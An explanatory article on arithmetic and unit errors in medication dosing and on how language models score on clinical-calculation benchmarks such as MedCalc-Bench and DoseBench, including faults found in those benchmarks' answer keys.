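# Arithmetic and unit errors in AI assistants that give medication and dosing advice

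## What a dose calculation involves

A dose calculation is the series of steps that turns a dosing rule and facts about a patient into an amount of medicine that someone can measure and give. Nurses, doctors and pharmacists do these calculations every working day, and parents do them at home. The arithmetic is mostly multiplication and division, but mistakes in it still injure and kill patients, often because someone misplaced a decimal point or mistook one unit for another.

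People now put the same questions to AI assistants, programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that answer in ordinary language. A parent types in a child's weight and asks how much paracetamol to give. A nurse asks for a pump rate, or a doctor asks for an estimate of a patient's kidney function. The assistant's answer depends on the same chain of steps, and an example with one child and one bottle shows most of the places where errors can occur.

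### From the rule to the syringe

Suppose a child who weighs 14 kg has a fever. The doctor prescribes liquid paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US) at 15 milligrams for each kilogram of body weight, or 15 mg/kg. The bottle at home contains 120 mg of paracetamol in every 5 mL.

The 15 mg/kg figure is the part of the dosing rule that people remember. bpacnz, a New Zealand organisation that writes prescribing advice, also specifies one dose every four to six hours, with no more than 1 g at once and no more than 60 mg/kg or 4 g in a day. The limits matter for heavier children. For a ten-year-old boy of 67 kg, 15 mg/kg comes to 1,005 mg, so the doctor gives 1 g.

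Next come the patient data. Here that means the weight, though a careful prescriber would also ask about the child's age, any liver or kidney trouble, and whether someone has already given paracetamol today under a brand name. The rule and the weight give the amount of drug:

14 kg × 15 mg/kg = 210 mg

Nobody can pour 210 mg from a bottle, so the calculation also needs the concentration, which is the amount of drug in a given volume. For this bottle it is 120 mg ÷ 5 mL, or 24 mg per mL. The volume follows:

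210 mg ÷ 24 mg/mL = 8.75 mL

Kilograms cancel in the first line and milligrams in the second, leaving millilitres. If the remaining unit is not a volume, a step is missing or inverted. This check does not catch a wrong number with the right unit. Four of these doses total 840 mg, exactly 60 mg/kg for this child, which is just within the daily limit.

In practice, the dose has to be rounded to a volume that a syringe can measure. bpacnz notes that people often work in steps of 0.5 mL, so the child gets 8.5 mL (204 mg) or 9 mL (216 mg), and four doses of 9 mL slightly exceed the limit. Healthify's *Paracetamol dosing chart and timing*, a New Zealand sheet for parents, groups children of 13 and 14 kg together and gives them 8 mL. In Britain, the NHS's *Paracetamol for children (Calpol)* sets the dose of this product by age, with 7.5 mL at two to three years and 10 mL at four to five. A 14 kg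 child is usually about three but may well be four, so the dose could be 180 mg or 240 mg. Each of these volumes is correct under at least one source's rule, but a test that accepted only 8.75 mL would reject them all.

In hospital, the last step may be to calculate a pump rate. Accord's *Paracetamol 10 mg/ml Solution for Infusion*, a manufacturer's dosing guide approved by the Irish regulator, lists a dose of 210 mg, or 21 mL, for a child weighing 14 kg, to be infused into a vein over 15 minutes. (The guide includes this dose for information, since Accord's own vials are for patients above 33 kg.) Giving 21 mL in 15 minutes requires a rate of 84 mL per hour.

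The dose calculation takes more steps for a drug given by continuous infusion. NursingCenter (2021), a training site for nurses, gives the example of an 85 kg patient on dopamine, a drug that supports blood pressure. The bag contains 800 mg in 250 mL, and the pump runs at 16 mL per hour. The concentration is 3.2 mg/mL, so the patient receives 51.2 mg per hour. That is about 853 micrograms per minute, or 10 micrograms per kilogram per minute, the unit a doctor would use to order it. To turn that order into a pump rate, a nurse has to factor in the patient's weight and convert micrograms to milligrams and minutes to hours.

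### What each slip does to the dose

The table shows six versions of the calculation for the 14 kg child. The first is correct, and each of the others contains exactly one error.

| What happens | Drug given | Volume | Multiple of the right dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing goes wrong | 210 mg | 8.75 mL | 1 |
| A weight of 31 lb passes for 31 kg | 465 mg | 19.4 mL | 2.2 |
| The decimal point moves one place | 2,100 mg | 87.5 mL | 10 |
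| 210 mg becomes 210 mL | 5,040 mg | 210 mL | 24 |
| The daily 60 mg/kg goes into each dose | 840 mg | 35 mL | 4 |
| The bottle is the 250 mg per 5 mL strength | 437.5 mg | 8.75 mL | 2.1 |

A kilogram is about 2.2 pounds, so an American scale would show 31 for this child. *A Weighty Mistake* (Bokser, 2013) describes a 17-month-old girl whose weight of 25 lb was entered into an emergency department's computer as 25 kg. The software multiplied correctly, and the doctors prescribed 225 mg of an antibiotic three times a day. The corrected dose was 113 mg. The girl's mother, a medical student, noticed the wrong weight on the discharge papers the next evening, after the girl had taken four of the larger doses. The girl came to no serious harm.

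A tenfold error is a dose ten times too large or too small, usually caused by a misplaced decimal point or zero. A parent would probably question 87.5 mL of syrup, but in small babies the wrong volume can look ordinary. The Specialist Pharmacy Service, which advises NHS staff on medicines, gives the example of a 3 kg newborn who needs 10 mg/kg of intravenous paracetamol, which is 30 mg, or 3 mL. Staff sometimes do this calculation in their heads and lose track of the zeros. A 50 mL vial holds enough for a child of 33 kg, so a nurse can draw up ten times the newborn's dose without opening another. *Medication errors involving intravenous paracetamol in children* (Vincent, Thompson and colleagues, 2024) analysed calls to the UK poisons service and found that tenfold overdoses of the drug were a common theme. A tenfold error on a dose of 15 mg/kg gives 150 mg/kg, far above the 60 mg/kg that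 the paper gives as the treatable dose.

Handwriting and keypads cause tenfold errors too. If a handwritten decimal point is faint, a nurse may read 1.0 mg as 10 mg or .5 mg as 5 mg. The *ISMPC List of Dangerous Abbreviations*, from the medication-safety organisation ISMP Canada, therefore rules out a lone zero after the decimal point (1.0 mg) and requires a zero before it (0.5 mg). *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*, a study of a newborn intensive care unit, describes a case in which staff set a pump to 0.3 mL per hour instead of the prescribed 0.03. References can also be wrong, and an assistant that copied one exactly would repeat its error. The Pharmacist's *Paracetamol infusion dosage for babies labelled ten times correct amount* reported that one leaflet for a paracetamol infusion gave babies of 10 kg or less a maximum of 75 mL instead of 7.5 mL.

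Reading milligrams as millilitres multiplies the dose by the concentration in mg/mL. For the syrup, the dose becomes 24 times too large, but the mistake ought to be obvious because 210 mL is so much liquid. For intravenous paracetamol, at 10 mg/mL, it becomes ten times too large. Elan Pharmaceuticals' *2003 Safety Alert* (2003) concerned a morphine solution of 20 mg/mL. A patient who should have had 5 mg got 5 mL, which is 100 mg. The mistake is hard to notice because 5 mL is only a teaspoonful. Some patients died of such overdoses.

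### Units, days and kidneys

Paracetamol syrup avoids several sources of error that arise with other drugs. One is the microgram, a thousandth of a milligram. Its symbol, µg, looks enough like mg that a hurried reader can give a thousand times the intended dose, so safety bodies ask prescribers to write "mcg" instead.

Insulin is measured in units of biological effect, not weight. The standard strength is 100 units per mL, but some products contain 200, 300 or 500. The Specialist Pharmacy Service points out that a unit is the same at every strength, so a patient who moves to a stronger version of the same brand should inject the same number of units in less liquid. Some people mistake the strength on the label for the dose. Others read the "U" in a handwritten "4U" as a zero and give 40, an error listed by the US safety organisation ISMP (2024). HSSIB, which investigates safety failures in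 English health care, reported on a 73-year-old woman whose high-strength insulin came in a pen that measures doses in units. Hospital staff drew the insulin out of the pen with an insulin syringe, which has its own scale in units, and she received more than her prescribed dose. Her blood sugar fell too low at least twice. If insulin contains 500 units per mL and the syringe is marked for 100, the patient gets five times the number of units shown on the scale.

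Blood test results are reported in different units in different countries. American laboratories mostly use milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), which measures weight, while most other countries use millimoles per litre (mmol/L), which counts molecules. Molecules differ in weight, so the conversion factor depends on the substance. Converting mg/dL to mmol/L means dividing by 18 for glucose and by 38.6 for cholesterol. A normal fasting glucose is below about 100 mg/dL, or 5.5 mmol/L. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Roche Diabetes Care, Inc., AccuChek Guide Meter* (2024) covered 48 glucose meters that might show the wrong unit. A user expecting mg/dL whose glucose was high, at 180, would see 10 and could mistake it for a dangerous low and eat sugar.

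Official tables also contain unit errors. The UK Kidney Association's *Appendix G* gives 0.011 as the factor for converting creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove, from micromoles per litre to mg/dL. The UK Renal Registry's 16th annual report lists the same factor for millimoles per litre, which is a thousandfold error. *Appendix G* also gives an odd factor for urea, 2.8. The registry's table gives 6.0 for urea and 2.8 for urea nitrogen, which is another way of reporting the same test.

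A dose calculation also depends on the period the stated amount covers. Some rules for children give an amount per day, to be divided up, and others give an amount for each dose. *Focus on Error Prevention* (Stewart, 2021) describes a prescription for a 10 kg child with an ear infection that read 80 mg/kg of amoxicillin twice daily. The pharmacy assistant entered it as written, which came to 16 mL per dose. The pharmacist found that the rule was 80 mg/kg per day and halved the volume to 8 mL. *Medication Overdose* (Kaushal, 2003) describes a 1994 case in which the error was not caught. A doctor ordered 4 grams of a cancer drug per square metre of body surface "over four days" for Betsy Lehman, a *Boston Globe* columnist, meaning 1 gram per square metre each day. Staff gave her the full four-day amount on each of the four days, and she died.

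Kidney function changes a dose because it changes how fast the drug leaves. In a patient who takes a drug regularly, the level in the blood climbs until the body removes the drug as fast as it arrives. At that point:

average level = dose per hour ÷ clearance

Clearance is the volume of blood that the body clears of the drug in an hour. If clearance halves, the same prescription produces twice the drug level. For drugs that leave through the kidneys, doctors estimate clearance from the creatinine in the patient's blood. NPS MedicineWise's *Prescribing in renal disease* sets the general threshold for adjustment at a creatinine clearance of 60 mL per minute, below which the prescriber reduces the dose, lengthens the gap between doses, or does both. The liver breaks down most paracetamol, so its dosing changes less. Below 30 mL per minute, Accord's guide lengthens the minimum gap between intravenous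 doses from four hours to six but keeps the dose the same. The creatinine result also has a unit, and an error in the number or unit carries through to the dose of any drug adjusted by it.

### Five ways for an answer to be wrong

These failures fall into five kinds, depending on where in the chain they happen. The distinction is useful because a remedy for one kind may do nothing for another.

1. Missing or misread input. The assistant does not have the child's weight and assumes one, or takes 31 lb for 31 kg, or never finds out that the bottle is the stronger one.
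2. Wrong rule. It treats a daily amount as a single dose, forgets the 1 g limit, or applies a rule for a different patient or route.
3. Wrong arithmetic. The numbers going in are right and the result is not, as when 210 ÷ 24 comes out as 87.5.
4. Wrong unit conversion. The assistant knows that the 31 is in pounds but multiplies by 2.2 when it should divide. The child now weighs 68 kg.
5. Wrong presentation of a correct result. It works out 8.75 mL and then tells the parent to "give 210", or names a volume without the strength of the liquid.

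These kinds of error are sometimes hard to tell apart. A dose 2.2 times too high might come from a misread chart or a skipped conversion, and the final number alone isn't enough to tell which. Using the wrong rule can also give a plausible dose. In Accord's guide, the intravenous dose is 7.5 mg/kg for children up to 10 kg and 15 mg/kg above that, so it jumps from 75 mg at 10 kg to 165 mg at 11 kg. At the lower rate, the 14 kg child would get 105 mg, half of what the guide lists.

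Experts disagree on whether a prescription should give the dose as both a weight and a volume. Accord's guide tells prescribers to write both the milligrams and the volume, while the Specialist Pharmacy Service lists prescriptions in both units among the possible causes of overdose. A second number lets the reader check the first, but the reader may also use the wrong one. Writing both is probably safer only when each number has its unit beside it and the prescription states the concentration that links them, as in "210 mg (8.75 mL of the 120 mg per 5 mL liquid)".

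### How a language model produces a number

An AI assistant runs on a language model, a program that continues a text one token at a time. Tokens may be whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks or digits. Models differ in how they split numbers into tokens. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen and early Llama models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have a token for every number of up to three digits. *IGC* (2025), a project to build a calculator into a model, found that Llama 3.1 groups digits in threes from the left. In that scheme, 210 is a single token and 2100 is the same token followed by a 0, so adding or omitting one token can cause a tenfold error.

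At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, a process called sampling. The software usually picks one of the most likely tokens, but the choice is often partly random, so two parents who type the same question may get 8.75 mL and 8.5 mL. Many assistants also write out their reasoning before they answer, sometimes where the user can't see it. Each line becomes part of the text that the model continues. Later steps can then use a result such as 14 × 15 = 210, but they can also use a wrong one, such as 2,100.

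The model can also pass the calculation to other software through a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format, such as 14 * 15 / 24. A calculator works out the answer and adds 8.75 to the text for the model to use. The arithmetic is then as reliable as a pocket calculator's, but the model still supplies all three numbers and writes the sentence that the parent reads. If the model had entered 31 instead of 14, the calculator would have returned 19.375.

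## How often the final number is wrong on tests of clinical calculation

Most evidence on how often language models get medical calculations wrong comes from one test, MedCalc-Bench, and its corrected versions. It covers clinical calculators, which are published formulas and scoring tables that turn patient data into a number for use in care, such as the creatinine clearance that guides dosing in kidney disease. Few of the calculators produce a dose, but much as in a dose calculation, a model has to find the patient's values, recall the rule and do the arithmetic.

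### The test and its first results

*MEDCALC-BENCH* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses 55 calculators that MDCalc, a website for clinicians, lists as popular. Of these, 36 are equation-based and apply a formula to return a continuous value or, in three cases, a date or a length of time. The other 19 are rule-based and add up points for criteria the patient meets. The team collected up to 20 patient notes for each calculator, 1,047 in all, many of them published case reports. The team found no suitable notes for 21 calculators, so it generated them from templates or had clinicians write them.

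Each case consists of a note and a question that names the calculator. One note describes an 87-year-old man who weighs 48 kg and has a creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL, and the question asks for his creatinine clearance by the Cockcroft-Gault equation. For a man, the equation is:

clearance = (140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine)

That gives 53 × 48 ÷ 100.8, or 25.24 mL per minute. For equations, an answer counts as correct if it is within 5% of the reference, so anything from 23.98 to 26.50 passes. Scores and dates have to match exactly.

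GPT-4 did best of the eight models in the 2024 paper. It got 20.8% of the cases right when it had to answer straight away, 37.9% when it reasoned step by step, and 50.9% when it was also given a worked example for the same calculator. On the 40 dosing cases, it got 6, 16 and 15 right under the same three conditions. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the scores are mostly of historical interest, but the gain from the worked example suggests that GPT-4 often lacked the formula.

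### Correct answers from wrong steps

A grader who looks only at the final number can't tell how the model reached it. The Cockcroft-Gault equation includes a further factor of 0.85 for women. A model that omits this factor still calculates the 87-year-old man's clearance correctly, but it overestimates a woman's by 18%. Similarly, a model that doesn't apply the 1 g limit on a dose of paracetamol gives correct doses for every small child and wrong ones only for heavier patients.

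The tolerance can also hide a misread value. If a model misread the man's age as 85, it would get 26.19, which passes. Scoring tables hide mistakes because different findings can earn the same points. The HEART score, which doctors use for patients with chest pain, gives one point for one or two risk factors and two points for three or more. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a 47-year-old man with diabetes and high blood pressure who was taking atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug. The model didn't infer that he had high cholesterol, so it gave him a score of 4 instead of 5. If he had also been a smoker, the same oversight wouldn't have changed the score, and the answer would have passed.

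To find errors of this kind, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) regraded the test step by step in *From Scores to Steps*. They first removed 108 faulty cases, which left 940. A second language model then checked whether each answer used a formula that matched a reference library, took every value correctly from the note, had valid arithmetic on every line, and reached the correct final answer. An answer counted as correct only if it passed all four checks. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%, so about three in ten of the answers that had seemed right no longer counted.

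Hidden mistakes probably explain only part of the drop. Wang and colleagues also replaced the 5% tolerance with one that depends on rounding, so an answer of 10.65 has to be within 0.005 of the right value. The judge also makes mistakes. On a sample of 46 questions, it agreed with medical experts 90% of the time about the formula but only 78% about the extracted values. The experts agreed with each other 85% of the time on both.

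The team also sorted the errors into eight types. The table gives the counts for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, when it reasoned step by step without other help.

| Error type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or invented formula | Using a different kidney equation from the one the patient needs | 757 |
| Arithmetic | Doing the operations in the wrong order | 426 |
| Missing value | Calculating without the patient's weight | 308 |
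| Clinical misinterpretation | Counting "trace ascites" (a little fluid in the abdomen) as none | 305 |
| Wrong value from the note | Using yesterday's creatinine | 301 |
| Unit conversion | Treating 134 µmol/L of creatinine as 134 mg/dL | 204 |
| Missing adjustment for sex, age or similar | Leaving out the 0.85 for women | 148 |
| Rounding | Rounding too far | 11 |

One answer can contain several errors, so the counts add up to far more than 940. The counts may also be somewhat high, because the judge considered each error type separately while human reviewers tended to note the most obvious mistake. In the unit example, a creatinine of 134 µmol/L is about 1.5 mg/dL, so a model that skipped the conversion would calculate a clearance about 88 times too low.

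Wang and colleagues added a worked example to the question, which gave the model the formula it needed. Formula errors fell from 757 to 295, but arithmetic errors rose slightly, from 426 to 455.

### Faults in the answer key

Some answers marked wrong on MedCalc-Bench were right, because the answer key contained errors. To make the key, the original team had GPT-4 extract the values from each note, asked medical professionals to check them, and ran them through its own calculator programs. Errors got through at each stage. One question asks for a blood measure called the anion gap, corrected for the blood protein albumin. The note gives no albumin level. GPT-4 had used the patient's haemoglobin, 17.1 g/dL, which is a physically impossible level for albumin, and the result went into the answer key.

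Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, estimated how common such faults are. They gave each note and question to five separate runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could use web search and code but didn't see the old answer. They generally kept a new answer only if at least four runs agreed, as happened in 887 of the 1,047 cases. In 220 of these, the new answer differed from the old one by more than 5%. In another 66, the runs agreed that the note lacked information the question needed. Together, these 286 cases make up 27% of the whole test. The count excludes the 160 cases in which too few runs agreed.

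Three physicians then worked out 50 of the disputed cases themselves. Their answers matched the recomputed answers in 74% of cases and the original answers in 20%. These cases were among those with the largest disagreements, so neither percentage describes the test as a whole. Only one physician worked on each case, but the result is still strong evidence that the original answer key was less accurate than the recomputed one.

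On the 66 unanswerable cases, a model that replied "the albumin level is missing" scored nothing, while one that invented a level might have scored a point. For an assistant that gives dosing advice, the first reply is far safer. The faults can also affect models that developers train on the data. Ye and colleagues trained one copy of a small model on the original answers and another on recomputed ones. Late in training, the first copy averaged 38% on the physicians' 50 cases and the second averaged 52%.

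Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, compared all 55 calculator programs with their clinical sources and fixed more than 20 errors. Because of a misspelled variable name, "liver_diease", a score for chronic illness never counted liver disease. Another program multiplied where it should have divided. Doctors compare the strengths of opioids by converting each dose to the equivalent amount of morphine, and the program for this used a factor of 0.13 instead of 2.4 for fentanyl patches. It would have converted a patch that releases 50 micrograms an hour to 6.5 mg of morphine a day instead of 120 mg.

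Krohn-Grimberghe worked alone and relied heavily on language models for the checking. Not every item on the list is a plain mistake, since one change replaced a liver score with its newer version. When rules change, two answers can both be defensible. Ye and colleagues give the example of methadone, another opioid. Older US guidance multiplied doses above 60 mg a day by 12 to get the morphine equivalent, while the current factor is 4.7. For 80 mg of methadone, the results are 960 mg and 376 mg. Some state guidelines still appear to use the older rule, so a model may give either figure depending on which source it follows.

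### Scores for newer models

Because of these corrections, a score is hard to interpret without knowing which version of the test was used. The original has 1,047 cases. Its developers released versions 1.1 and 1.2 in November 2025, and then a separate edition, MedCalc-Bench Verified, with 1,100 cases. Ye and colleagues estimate that version 1.2 replaced about 70% of the original test cases and answers. A higher score on a later version may therefore reflect different cases as well as a better answer key.

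Anthropic reported in January 2026 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 54.4%, but did not say which version of the test it used. Ye and colleagues let the same model use Python code for the arithmetic, and it scored 62.6% on the original version and 80.5% on version 1.2. They concluded that Anthropic had probably used the original.

The table keeps the versions and the kinds of help apart.

| Model | Version | Help | Correct | Source |
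|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four frontier models, February 2026 | Original answers, 887 cases | Web search and code | 62.5–69.4% | Ye and colleagues |
| The same four | Recomputed answers, same cases | Web search and code | 16–23 points higher | Ye and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.2 | Python | 65.3% | Ye and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2 | Python | 80.5% | Ye and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Verified | None | 34.8% | Krohn-Grimberghe |
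| Qwen3-8B, a small model | Verified | None | 31.6% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Verified | Python | 86.2% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B with calculators written by GPT-5.5 | Verified | Ready-made code | 86.7% | Zhong and colleagues |

The scores in the first row are close to the highest that a good model could get. The old and new answers agree in 601 of the 887 cases, or 68%, so a model that reproduced every new answer would score about 68% on the old key. One of the four models scored slightly higher, which was possible only because it matched some of the answers that the recomputation had rejected. On the recomputed answers, the four models scored between 78% and 92%. Those scores may be slightly too high, because the 887 cases are the ones on which five runs of another model could agree.

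Results without tools are much lower. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models of all sizes on 30 medical benchmarks and reported a mean score of 43.9% on MedCalc-Bench without a calculator. Access to tools raised some models' scores considerably and lowered others'. *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* (Mao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) introduced a Chinese-language test with more calculators and 709 calculation tasks. The best model without special training, Qwen3-235B-A22B, scored 31.1% on it.

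### Giving the model the formula

Doctors don't memorise most of these formulas, and Krohn-Grimberghe argues that tests shouldn't require models to do so either. In open-book prompting, the question comes with the formula or scoring table. GLM-4.6V, a mid-range Chinese model, scored 51.9% on the 1,100 Verified cases without the formula and 81.5% with it. Detailed instructions on how to read the note and lay out the working added only another half a point. Open-book prompting raised GLM-4.7's score from 36.0% to 85.5% on a sample of 275 cases.

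The 51.9% may be too high for a model working unaided. Both models could run Python, and Krohn-Grimberghe suspects that GLM-4.6V sometimes did so without being told to. That would help explain why it clearly beat its successor when neither had the formula. Wang and colleagues found a similar effect with a different model when they removed the formula lookup from MedRaC, their medical calculation system, and its accuracy fell from 64.7% to 25.6%.

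With the formula and the extra instructions, GLM-4.6V still got 198 cases wrong. Krohn-Grimberghe gave those cases to GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, along with the formula, web search and tools. It solved 140. Of the remaining 58, Krohn-Grimberghe judged that 29 were probably real mistakes by the model, 19 came from faults in the answer key or the grading, and 10 were too ambiguous to settle. The estimate of what a strong model could achieve follows by addition:

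(902 + 140) ÷ 1,100 = 94.7%

(902 + 140 + 19 + 10) ÷ 1,100 = 97.4%

The 902 are the cases that GLM-4.6V had already solved. GPT-5.2 was not tested on them, and the estimate assumes that it would have got every one right. Krohn-Grimberghe considers this reasonable for a stronger model but concedes that it may not always hold. Strong models sometimes get easy questions wrong, and if GPT-5.2 had missed 3% of the 902, the lower figure would be about 92%. The audit of the answer key also did not check whether any of the 902 had been marked correct for matching a faulty answer. Krohn-Grimberghe rightly calls both figures upper bounds.

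Krohn-Grimberghe divides the difficulty of the test into three parts. Recalling the formula accounts for about 30 percentage points, the gap between GLM-4.6V's scores with and without the formula. Arithmetic accounts for 5 to 13 points. Input extraction, which means finding the right values, units and dates in the note, accounts for 3 to 5 points.

The first of these estimates is well supported, and for GLM-4.7 the gap was even larger. The division between arithmetic and extraction is much less certain because it is based largely on the gap between GLM-4.6V and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 is better at both reading notes and arithmetic, so some of the 140 cases it corrected may have been reading errors. In Zhong and colleagues' system, where code did all the arithmetic, extraction errors alone accounted for 80 wrong answers in 1,100, or about 7%. The model that read the notes was small, and a larger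 one might have made fewer errors.

Extraction errors also tend to matter for dosing. One note in the audit describes a 51-year-old man weighing 49 kg, whose creatinine was 1.0 mg/dL at an outpatient visit and 2.0 six days later in the emergency department. The question called for the second value, but GLM-4.7 used the first, which gives a clearance of 60.6 mL per minute instead of 30.3. Since 60 is the usual threshold for reducing a dose, a doctor who relied on the model's answer could have given him a full dose when he needed less.

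### Is 5% the right tolerance for a dose?

Only two of the 55 calculators concern dosing, and they supply 40 of the 1,047 original cases. One converts opioid doses to morphine equivalents, and the other converts a dose of one steroid to an equivalent dose of another. Neither calculates the volume to draw into a syringe. Several other calculators, especially creatinine clearance, matter to dosing indirectly, but neither the test nor its tolerance for error was designed to show whether a model can dose a patient safely.

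A 5% tolerance is too strict for the 14 kg child's 210 mg dose of paracetamol. It allows 199.5 to 220.5 mg, or about 8.3 to 9.2 mL of the syrup. Rounding to 8.5 or 9 mL would pass, but the doses that Healthify and the NHS give for such a child would all fail.

The tolerance is too loose near a limit. An answer of 220 mg passes, but four such doses total 880 mg, which exceeds the child's daily maximum of 840 mg. If a patient's true clearance is 58 mL per minute and the model answers 60.5, the error is only about 4%, but it moves the patient across the threshold for a lower dose. Insulin pens commonly deliver whole units, so the only acceptable answer for a 4-unit dose is 4.

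A narrower tolerance catches more arithmetic errors, but it requires a very accurate answer key. The program that Mao and colleagues use to mark answers when training models allows only 1%. One Verified case asks for the dexamethasone equivalent of 162.935 mg of hydrocortisone, and the reference answer is 6.029 mg. By the usual equivalence of 20 mg of hydrocortisone to 0.75 mg of dexamethasone, the answer should be 6.11 mg. The reference answer matches the result of shortening the conversion factor from 0.0375 to 0.037, and Krohn-Grimberghe's list of faults includes rounding in the middle of this conversion. The two answers differ by 1.4%, so a 1% tolerance would mark the correct answer wrong.

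The bigger problem for dosing is that any pass mark counts all failures equally, whether an answer is 6% too high or ten times too high. Two models with the same accuracy could therefore pose very different risks. A dosing test should report how far off the wrong answers are and mark each answer by whether the dose is within the limits for that patient and product.

### What error rate to expect

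Results on the corrected tests suggest that a strong model that can run code but has to remember the formula gets roughly 14% to 20% of answers wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lower error rate, on the Verified cases, and Sonnet 4.5 had the higher one, on version 1.2. The results from Ye and colleagues are consistent with this: the four frontier models they tested with search and code got between 8% and 22% of answers wrong. More recent models may do better.

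If the model has the formula as well as tools, the error rate could be as low as 5%, or 3% after allowing for faulty and ambiguous cases. These are best-case estimates that combine results from two models. Mid-range models with the formula have measured error rates of 15% to 18%.

Without help, the error rate is much higher, though how much higher is harder to say for the strongest models. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, got 65% of the Verified cases wrong. The mean error rate in Warner and colleagues' tests, which included many small models, was 56%. The leading models of late 2026 probably do better than that without tools, but they are unlikely to do as well as they do with code.

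A parent's question about paracetamol involves simpler arithmetic than most of these calculators, and a model is more likely to have learned the rule, so the error rate for such questions could well be lower. But the parent doesn't name a formula or supply a full patient note, so the model has to choose the rule and detect when the child's weight or the strength of the medicine is missing. MedCalc-Bench hardly tests either skill.

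## Collecting the inputs: earlier doses, timing, weight and product strength

Language models can do dose arithmetic very well when the question contains every number. In *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?*, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.0, both now old, were 100% accurate on children's doses, while nurses averaged 93%. Patients often leave some of those numbers out. One Reddit user asked about taking another 500 mg of paracetamol because the first 500 mg hadn't worked well enough. The answer depends on how long ago the first dose was, and the user didn't say.

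In hospital, a missing fact is often in the patient's notes, but at home the patient may be the only person who has it. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "What should I take for a headache?" The question is clear, and a model may know all the relevant medicine, but the answer changes if the person is pregnant, has liver disease or takes a blood thinner. More training or a web search can't supply those facts, so the assistant has to ask for them.

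### What an assistant has to know

| Fact | Why the answer depends on it |
|---|---|
| Earlier doses and their times | An adult who took 1,000 mg of paracetamol three hours ago has to wait, while one who took it seven hours ago may be able to take more |
| Product strength | Two Tylenol tablets contain 650 mg of paracetamol in the regular version and 1,000 mg in the extra-strength one |
| Other products with the same ingredient | Paracetamol in a cold remedy counts towards the same daily limit |
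| Weight | At 15 mg/kg, a 10 kg child gets 150 mg and a 20 kg child gets 300 mg |
| Kidney and liver function | A drug builds up if the organ that removes it works poorly |
| Recent insulin | An earlier injection may still be lowering the patient's glucose |

The maximum daily dose can also depend on the country. *Accuracy of Caregiver Dosing of Acetaminophen and Ibuprofen for Febrile Children* notes that a New Zealand formulary allows children up to 30 mg/kg of ibuprofen a day, while the US limit is 40 mg/kg.

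Timing is easy to get wrong because the daily limit applies to any 24-hour period. The label of Extra Strength Tylenol allows two 500 mg caplets every six hours and no more than six caplets, or 3,000 mg, in 24 hours. Suppose someone takes two caplets at 2 pm, two at 8 pm and two at 2 am, then asks an assistant at 8 am about taking two more. Six hours have passed since the last dose, and the person has taken only two caplets since midnight. But the total for the past 24 hours is already 3,000 mg, so the next dose has to wait until 2 pm. If the person mentions only the 2 am dose, an assistant that doesn't ask about earlier ones will probably approve a fourth dose.

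### What people leave out

Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025), in *What's Up, Doc?*, collected about 11,000 real health conversations with chatbots. In 55% of them, the user sent a single message. Some users asked for a treatment first and gave their medical history in a later message, which a chatbot doesn't receive if the user stops after one. One user asked how to lower a laboratory value and only afterwards mentioned that a clinician had called it genetic and said nothing could be done.

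People leave out information even when they have all the facts in front of them. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios to discuss with a chatbot or research in their own way. The researchers read 30 of the chatbot conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and only seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. The chatbots were older models, but it was the users who left out the information.

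People often don't know which facts affect the dose. In *Parental awareness and practices regarding paracetamol use in children*, a survey in Pakistan, only 38.3% of parents named the child's weight as a factor. Another 31.6% named the severity of the illness, and 28.7% went by what they had given before. A parent who thinks a worse fever calls for a bigger dose will describe the fever and may not mention the child's weight.

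Chatbots have been poor at asking patients for relevant information. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) had physicians review 888 replies from four chatbots of late 2024. The most common fault was not asking about the patient's history. Nearly all the replies gave an answer without asking questions first, but the physicians counted this as a fault only if it made the reply worse. When asked how to lower blood pressure quickly, Gemini recommended foods rich in potassium, which could raise potassium enough to stop the heart in someone with chronic kidney disease.

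Sometimes the user has already supplied a relevant fact in an earlier conversation. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) examines 15,555 health conversations that people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan had with ChatGPT. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, first rated the safety of each reply on its own, then rated it again with any relevant information the user had revealed earlier. With that information, about a quarter of the conversations that had looked safe were rated unsafe for that user. One of the researchers also read 128 conversations that Gemini had rated high-risk without the earlier information, and a quarter of them contained harmful treatment advice, a category that includes unsafe dosage guidance. The ratings measure risk, not injury, and no clinician checked them, but they suggest that an assistant with a memory should use it before suggesting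 a dose.

### DoseBench

*Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can apply the label of a common painkiller and detect when a question lacks information needed to answer it. The test, DoseBench, contains 230 questions about adults taking paracetamol or ibuprofen. The team took 145 from Reddit, adapted 77 from medical datasets and wrote eight.

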